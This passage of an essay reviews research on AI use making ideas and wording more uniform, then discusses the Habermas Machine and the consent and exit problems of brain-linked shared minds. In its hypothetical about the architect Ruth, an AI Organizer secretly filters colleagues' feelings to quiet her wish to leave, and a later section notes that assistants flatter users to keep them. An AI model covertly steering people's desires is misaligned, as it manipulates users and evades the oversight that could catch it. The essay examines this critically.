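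As in the vote with a good adviser, each person gains by doing something that makes the group worse off. A novelist who gives up AI ideas to protect the variety of fiction loses the benefit of those ideas and makes almost no difference to that variety. People may not notice the problem. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Barrett Anderson and colleagues in which people who brainstormed with a language model felt more productive while their ideas became more alike.

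On average, using AI makes people's work slightly more similar. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an increase in similarity of 0.334 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen piece made with AI would be more typical of its group than one made without AI about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

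The effect was larger when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transportation, than when they listed uses for a paperclip. That is unfortunate, because varied ideas matter more for practical problems like public transportation. But the experiments measured similarity of content, not whether people made the same mistakes, so we can't use the 0.334 in the voting example to calculate how much worse a group would decide.

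Findings from outside the laboratory differ on whether AI makes people's ideas or their writing styles more alike. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas, yet raters found them more creative. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in an analysis of more than 880,000 texts of various kinds, AI made writing styles more similar but left the overall meaning unchanged.

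Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied computer code submitted to contests on the website Kaggle from 2019 to mid-2026. The text of the code became more alike, and when contestants needed an arbitrary starting number, they increasingly picked 42, an old programmers' joke that language models repeat. But Burtch found no evidence that their approaches to the problems had converged.

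These results may be compatible if people use AI in different ways. An office worker who has AI polish a finished report keeps the ideas but loses some of the style. A nervous applicant who asks what to write about may get the same suggestion as thousands of others. Kaggle contestants compete for a score, so they have a reason to look for an approach their rivals have missed. This explanation is a guess, and some of the disagreement could also come from the three studies measuring meaning in different ways.

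In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Grimmett describes a March 2026 opinion paper that warns of a loss of "collective wisdom" if chatbots go on standardizing how people write and reason. The college essays give some support to the fear about reasoning, but the code gives little. Losing individual style would matter too, but a group can make good decisions even if its members all write in the same bland way.

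### After people stop using it

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, tested whether people return to their own ideas once they stop using the chatbot. For a week, 61 college students did creative tasks. Everyone worked alone on the first and seventh days, and half used ChatGPT on the five days in between. About a month later, they all did one more task without ChatGPT.

ChatGPT improved the students' ideas while they had it, but on the seventh day their ideas were no better than the other group's. Their ideas also became more alike. On a scale similar to the one in *Artificial Hivemind*, similarity within the ChatGPT group was 0.09 to 0.16 higher than within the other group during the five days. The gap shrank to 0.03 on the seventh day, but was 0.06 a month later (0.39 against 0.33).

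The gap was larger after a month than after a day, which is odd because a habit picked up from ChatGPT should fade. The follow-up had only one task, listing uses for a sponge, and about 30 people in each group, so a few students or the choice of object could explain the difference. Some students may also have kept using ChatGPT in their own time.

In more recent work, De Rooij and Biskjaer did a separate analysis of studies that gave people new tasks after they had used AI, and again found more similar ideas. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that they call this evidence preliminary because it comes from only a few studies.

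The evidence about words is much stronger. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied more than 800,000 podcast episodes that software had classified as unscripted. They compared words that ChatGPT favors with words whose use had followed a similar trend before its release. In science and technology podcasts, people said "delve" about 44% more often than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT came out.

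By the end of the data, "delve" had fallen to about 15% below its expected level in those podcasts. The decline began around the time OpenAI released a newer free model and people were learning that the word was a sign of AI writing. Speakers may have dropped it to avoid sounding like a chatbot. Words less known as signs of AI writing, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common. This suggests people can resist an influence mainly when they recognize it.

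Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, for instance "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures for a future human partner. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. People pick up words from one another in the same way, but a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, so it can influence far more people than a friend can.

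### From the chatbot to the team

In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova asked whether an AI's words also spread into conversations between people. In their first experiment, 97 people answered customer complaints using ChatGPT, which a hidden instruction had made either warm or formal. An interviewer who didn't know which version each person had used then asked them in person how a team should handle complaints.

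An average utterance in the interviews contained 3.00 words that the speaker had seen from ChatGPT. Many were words anyone would use about complaints, so Riedl and colleagues also compared the same utterances with what people using the other version had seen, and found 2.79 matching words. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it amounts to about one extra word in every five utterances. It also shows that the same model can push people in different directions when given different instructions, so sharing a model need not make everyone sound the same.

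In the second experiment, 20 teams of three or four people spent 40 minutes on a puzzle by video call. At fixed times, they heard recorded messages from a voice that the researchers presented as an AI assistant. Teams talked more about whatever the voice had just mentioned and adopted some of its terms, although 77% of participants did not see it as a member of the team. When its messages were unhelpful, teams resisted its terms for the central parts of the puzzle but still picked up its terms for minor ones.

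Teams that got unhelpful messages from the AI in a robotic voice seem to have bonded against it instead of coming into line with it. They often said "we", while teams that got equally unhelpful messages in a human voice rarely did. Only five teams heard each version, so these differences are tentative.

Riedl and colleagues accept that a printed instruction sheet would probably have had similar effects. A person who keeps mentioning a topic will also get a group talking about it. But one assistant could draw attention to the same things in millions of meetings, which may be new. Attention matters for independent thought because people seldom form a view about something nobody has brought up. Unlike the experiments with slanted writing assistants, though, these experiments didn't test whether anyone's opinions changed.

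### An AI that looks for common ground

The convergence in these studies was a side effect, but in 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments in *Science* with an AI designed to bring people's views closer together. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his work on public debate.

Members of a British group each wrote an opinion on a political question. One language model used these opinions to draft several statements that the whole group might accept. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) explains that a second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose one. The members then criticized the chosen statement, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

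Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the revised statements received more approval than the first ones, and groups were less divided at the end than at the start.

The AI included dissenting opinions in the statements it wrote. Its first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones tended to give the minority more than its share. Suppose four people want to close a street to cars and a shopkeeper objects. A proportional statement might briefly mention the shopkeeper's deliveries, while the revised one might make delivery access a condition of the plan, which some of the four could call unfair.

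Unlike asking a chatbot for an opinion, the procedure also protects independence, because people write down their views before they see any AI output. A group that votes first and discusses afterwards benefits from its variety of views and can still reach an agreement. However, members whose views have grown closer may bring less variety to the next question.

It is not clear why the groups became less divided. *Democratic AI is Possible* notes that the system gives people no new information about the issue, so they were responding either to one another's opinions or to how the AI had worded them. Learning that the shopkeeper has a good point is a sound reason to change one's mind. But a smoothly worded statement might also make people feel they agree when they still want different things.

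Later critics have objected to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, and that software designed to maximize agreement may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own views by talking. Palomo Hernández adds that whoever designs such a system decides what counts as a good outcome, for instance by choosing how to combine the rankings. An older system, Pol.is, avoids part of this problem by having people vote on one another's statements and showing them where the group divides, instead of writing a single statement for everyone.

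These systems also take time, because people still have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) describes this as the main limit on them and explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would let far more people take part, but they might no longer write down their own opinions first. If the representatives ran on models as similar as the ones Wenger and Kenett tested, they might also contribute much less variety than the same number of people would.

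## Whether a person could freely join a shared mind and leave it

People volunteered for the Habermas Machine experiments, gave their opinions and left. Supporters and critics of merging agree that taking part in a shared mind should be voluntary too. After a discussion, people can still decide whether to come back for another, but a deep enough link could change the desires and judgment they would use to decide whether to stay.

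### The objection from consent

Danaher and Petersen consider two reasons why their own insistence on consent might make no sense. One is that consent matters only in a world of separate individuals, so anyone who fully embraced the hivemind would have no use for consent. The other is that nobody can validly consent to join, just as nobody can validly consent to become a slave.

They partly accept the point about separate individuals. They think that in a completely merged society, individuals might have no moral standing and consent would be irrelevant. But many people now live in societies that care a great deal about individuals, and a change this large should respect the rules of the society making it. Consent would therefore be necessary until the merger was well advanced, even if only "for legacy reasons" toward the end.

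This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks consent is pointless from the start, but it gives the weakest protection to the people who may need it most. Because there is no sharp line between a partial merger and a complete one, somebody would have to judge when a member no longer had a say, and a group that wanted to keep a reluctant member would have a motive to make that judgment too early. It would be safer to treat anyone who might still be a separate person as one, and to ask for consent again at each stage, since a person who agrees to share what they see has not thereby agreed to share their memories.

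Danaher and Petersen reply that slavery is terrible because it is irreversible and because slaves still feel like individuals but have lost their freedom. Members of a hivemind need not be in that position. If they stayed separate enough, they "could and should" be free to withdraw. If the merger dissolved them as individuals, Danaher and Petersen's comparison with voluntary euthanasia would apply instead, and people who think someone can rationally consent to die should accept that someone can rationally consent to merge.

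This leaves out the member who is still an individual and should be free to withdraw, but can't. Mill thought people should be free to make even foolish choices about their own lives, but not to sell themselves into slavery, because that uses freedom to give up all later freedom. The same argument would apply to a partial merger with no way out, however happily the person had joined.

The comparison with euthanasia is also weaker than it seems. Dutch law, for example, allows euthanasia only for unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement, and requires an independent doctor to see the patient. Most people considering a hivemind would presumably be healthy. Unlike someone who has died, a merged person would also go on serving the collective with their body and skills. The collective would therefore gain by recruiting, which is a reason for stricter safeguards than those for euthanasia.

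### Choosing without knowing

Even with good safeguards, people might not know what they were agreeing to. Nyholm suggested in his debate with Danaher that merging could be a "transformative experience", a term from the philosopher L. A. Paul. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) explains the term with an example in which Dracula offers to make someone a vampire. The person can learn a lot about vampires beforehand, but not what it is like to be one, and becoming one will permanently change what they care about. Paul thinks some ordinary choices are like this, especially having a first child.

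The usual way to make a big decision is to estimate how good each possible outcome would be and how likely it is, then choose the option with the highest expected value:

expected value = Σ (probability of outcome × value of outcome)

A person who has never shared anyone else's feelings may be unable to judge how good or bad life in a shared mind would be for them. Even if they could, they would have to decide whether to rely on their current preferences or the ones they would have after joining. Someone who treasures solitude may rate a shared mind very low, but after a year inside it they may find solitude unbearable and rate the shared mind very high.

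Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies. Elizabeth Harman argues that people can learn something about parenthood by caring for a much younger sibling. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue that it would be rational to look into a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, even if nobody can describe the experience. Rachel McKinnon points out that the alternative can be bad enough to make the choice rational, as it is for some trans people who are severely depressed before they transition. By the same reasoning, a completely paralyzed woman who could not communicate might reasonably accept a link whose effects she couldn't imagine.

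In *Becoming a Vampire*, Paul accepts that people could decide based on how others generally respond, but objects that they would no longer be deciding from their own point of view. That loss seems tolerable if the statistics are good, since people choose medical treatments partly this way.

So ignorance alone is not a reason to forbid joining. Farbod Akhlaghi even argues that people have a duty not to interfere when others make such choices, because those others are choosing who to become. But ignorance is a good reason to keep the choice reversible, and Jennifer Lackey makes a similar argument about prison sentences. A life sentence without parole prevents judges from ever considering evidence that the prisoner has changed, and an irrevocable merger would prevent people from acting on what they learned about it.

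Danaher and Petersen recommend trying moderate forms of merging before taking any irreversible step. Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave similar advice about big decisions in general, which couples follow when they live together before marrying. Trials would help, but someone who had only shared images for a month would know little about what it is like to have no private thoughts. Small steps can also add up to a large change that is hard to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a decades-long relationship in which no single coffee or dinner transforms either person, but both are very different by the end.

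The earlier worry about gradual merging was that each step changes the person who approves the next. One remedy would be to require people to disconnect completely for a while before they decide on a deeper link. Earlier links would still have changed them, but the current link would not be influencing them as they decided.

### Why approval from members proves little

The mystery box argument works only if the people who looked inside are reliable witnesses. In Paul's story, Dracula's minions are delighted with their new lives, and a friend who has already become a vampire is sure that the person deciding whether to become one would be happy too. Paul asks how far anyone should trust them, since the bite may have distorted what they want.

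Approval can be a poor guide even if nothing has distorted it. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler have defended policies that steer people's choices if they leave those people better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that this test gives no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. A woman who joined a shared mind might be glad of it at 50, but she might have been equally glad if she had never joined.

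A link that could shape approval would make the problem much worse. Suppose that joining is equally likely to be good or bad for a person. If 90% of those it was good for say they are content, and only 20% of those it was bad for do, the chance that it was good for a contented member is

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 82%

If the link makes 85% of the badly off members also say they are content, the chance falls to about 51%, hardly better than not asking. These members need not be lying. Complaints would still be informative, because they would come from people the link had failed to make content.

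### A member who says she is content

Imagine that Ruth, an architect, links her brain with those of four colleagues through an AI Organizer, using a device far more advanced than any that exists. She keeps her own personality, and her contract lets her leave at a month's notice. During the first year she sometimes wants to leave. The Organizer's developer trained it to keep groups working well, and it has learned that her doubts pass if it lets through more of her colleagues' affection and less of their irritation. After two years she rarely thinks about leaving, and she sincerely says she is content.

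Harry Frankfurt would look at how Ruth's desires fit together now. He compared several drug addicts, including one who hates his addiction and takes the drug against his will. Another, the willing addict, is glad to want the drug and would do whatever was necessary to regain the desire if it lost its power over him, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*. Ruth resembles the willing addict because she wants to stay and is glad that she wants to, so on Frankfurt's view she stays of her own free will.

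But Frankfurt also held that the willing addict's will is not free, because he would take the drug even if he wished he didn't want it. Similarly, Ruth is doing what she wants, but she might be unable to want anything else. If she began to wish that she wanted to leave, the Organizer would presumably calm that wish too.

A deeper problem for Frankfurt is that the link might change what Ruth thinks of her own desires. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) points out that people's higher-order preferences can differ before and after such a change. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) discusses "psychological twins", two people with identical minds, one who developed normally and one whom a brainwasher produced. Suppose Ruth's colleague Anna has the same desires but grew content because she got to know the others. An account based only on the present can't distinguish Ruth from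 Anna. According to Weimer, Frankfurt seems to have accepted this result, at least when discussing free action and responsibility. Most people, though, would want to know how Ruth came to be content.

John Christman's original theory makes that history decisive. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions, which amount to the following:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention.
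2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection was responsible for this lack of resistance.
3. The person's reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Ruth's desire to stay probably fails the test. She didn't know what the Organizer was doing, and if she had known in the first year, she would very likely have objected. By the second year she might not have objected, but the Organizer had then been interfering with her reflection for months.

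The case is harder if the contract said plainly that the Organizer would calm passing doubts and Ruth welcomed this, as a smoker might ask friends to talk her out of a cigarette. Her desire to stay might then meet all three conditions, but an example from Mele shows why that may not be enough. Alice, an addiction specialist, deliberately makes herself addicted to heroin to study the experience. She later decides that the experiment is too dangerous, but she can't get rid of her desire for the drug. Although she developed the desire autonomously, she no longer has it autonomously. Mele therefore proposed that a person keeps a desire autonomously only if they can shed it or don't rationally judge that they should.

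Alice fails this condition, but Ruth may pass it, because she doesn't think she should stop wanting to stay. Whether she passes depends on whether that judgment is rational when the Organizer has been filtering the evidence about her colleagues. Mele's later theory deals better with the secret version of the case. As Weimer explains, a desire is compelled under this theory if the person can't shed it because it arose in a way that bypassed their control over their own mind. In the version with the honest contract, Ruth used that control to authorize the bypass, so she joined autonomously. But if the Organizer keeps her from ever reconsidering the authorization, her contract has much the same effect as Mill's slave contract.

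One could object that caring for a baby also changes what parents want, partly through hormones. Few parents agreed to the details, yet hardly anyone thinks a devoted mother lacks autonomy. *Autonomy and History* argues more generally that many autonomous desires lack the origins that philosophers ask for. That seems right, so an odd history alone can't show that a desire isn't autonomous. The important difference is that the Organizer detects Ruth's doubts and acts to remove them, whereas parents who regret having children usually know that they do.

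Mikhail Valdman holds that a desire's origin doesn't matter if the person has deliberately decided that it is worth keeping. Under Christman's revised theory, it matters whether someone who reflected on a desire, knowing how it arose, would feel alienated from it. Both views suggest telling Ruth what happened and letting her decide. Weimer doubts that such reflection can settle the matter, because Ruth would be reflecting with the mind that the process had produced. A manipulator could make an implanted value so central that people judged everything else by it.

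His objection is very strong if Ruth reflects while connected, because the Organizer could calm any alarm she felt as she read the report. It is weaker if she has been disconnected for several months. In the first weeks she might want to go back only because she missed the others badly. If she still wanted to return months later, knowing what the Organizer had done, her choice would deserve much more respect than anything she said while connected.

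### What a real exit would require

Ruth's contract gives her the right to leave, but she will probably never use it. A real exit would have to meet at least four conditions.

Members must be able to form the wish to leave, so the link should not detect their doubts about it and act on them, even kindly. Regular disconnection would help, because members could think without the link. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a completely merged couple who turn back into two people for a few hours each week. They use the case to ask whose wishes should count if the separate people refuse an antidepressant that the merged mind wants. The hours apart could also be a safeguard, if each person could use them to decide not to merge again.

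To leave freely, a member needs skills and relationships that survive outside the shared mind. If Ruth needed her colleagues' brains to remember her training, or had let all her other friendships lapse, she could lose most of what she had by leaving. The device could store her memories separately and return them, and she could do some work alone to stay in practice. The people she left would also lose something. Zohny and Savulescu think that when one partner in a merger wants a "divorce", separation may be justified because nobody should have to share their experiences, though they would consider both partners' interests. A notice period seems a fair way to take the others' interests into account, but letting them veto her departure does not.

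Life outside must also be bearable, or people can't freely refuse to join. If every architecture firm hired only linked teams, Ruth could leave the link only by leaving her profession. Not every disadvantage makes a choice unfree, since people who refuse to learn to read also miss out on most jobs. A reasonable minimum is that someone without a link can earn a living, get medical care and deal with the government. A society might meet that standard for a while and then fail it as more people joined, even if nobody intended to force anyone.

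Finally, someone outside the shared mind has to be able to check it, because Ruth can't discover from within that the Organizer is filtering her colleagues' feelings. An inspector would need the device's records, some independence from the company, and an account of what Ruth valued before she joined. Ruth could write that account herself as an advance directive, a document with instructions for others to follow if she later loses the ability to decide. Zohny and Savulescu suggest that the directive could include conditions for ending the merger, such as a major departure from her core values.

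They also give an example of how this could go wrong. A woman with Parkinson's disease has asked in advance that any treatment preserve her personality. A brain stimulator controls her tremor but makes her more impulsive and gives her new interests. When doctors offer an adjustment that might reverse these changes, she refuses because she likes who she has become. Parfit described a similar case, in which a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune tells his wife to regard him as gone if he ever loses his ideals. In both cases, the earlier self wants to bind a later self who disagrees.

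There is no generally accepted answer to this, but Ruth's directive could avoid part of the problem. If her values changed a great deal, it could require only a long disconnection and an independent interview, and leave the final decision to her. This would override her wishes for a few months, which is a real drawback, but it would not force her to go back to being someone she no longer wanted to be.

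None of these measures would work for a complete merger. If two people had become one new mind, there might be nobody left to disconnect and ask, and separating them might destroy the new person without bringing back the old ones. Someone could still choose such a merger but would have to regard it as final. The freedom to withdraw that Danaher and Petersen promise can apply only to members who remain individuals.

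### Leaving an assistant

Heavy users of AI assistants already meet some of these conditions. They can want to stop, since a chatbot has no access to their brains, and the people whom Velez and colleagues covertly tried to persuade became slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot. But an assistant that flatters its users makes them less likely to want to stop. And if users ask their assistant whether they depend on it too much, its maker may profit from the answer.

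Lost skills are a more immediate problem, as the experiments on note-taking and memory suggest. Someone who has let an assistant write every difficult message for five years may find it hard to write one alone. They could probably relearn how, but Ruth could not relearn memories held in someone else's brain. Relationships may also suffer if the assistant has become the person's main confidant.

Whether people can stop using AI depends largely on their employers. A retired teacher can give up her AI assistant, but a programmer whose manager sets targets on the assumption that everyone uses AI may have to keep using it or find another job. For such people, Minow's proposed right to opt out would need to cover work as well as the services they buy.

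Outsiders can check a chatbot's influence on a person more easily than they could check a shared mind's. A friend may notice that someone has started to repeat a chatbot's opinions, and can say so without the chatbot intervening. But the company that makes the chatbot holds most of the evidence about how it affects people over several years. Users can run a simpler test themselves by going without the chatbot for a few weeks, then deciding which tasks they want to give back to it.
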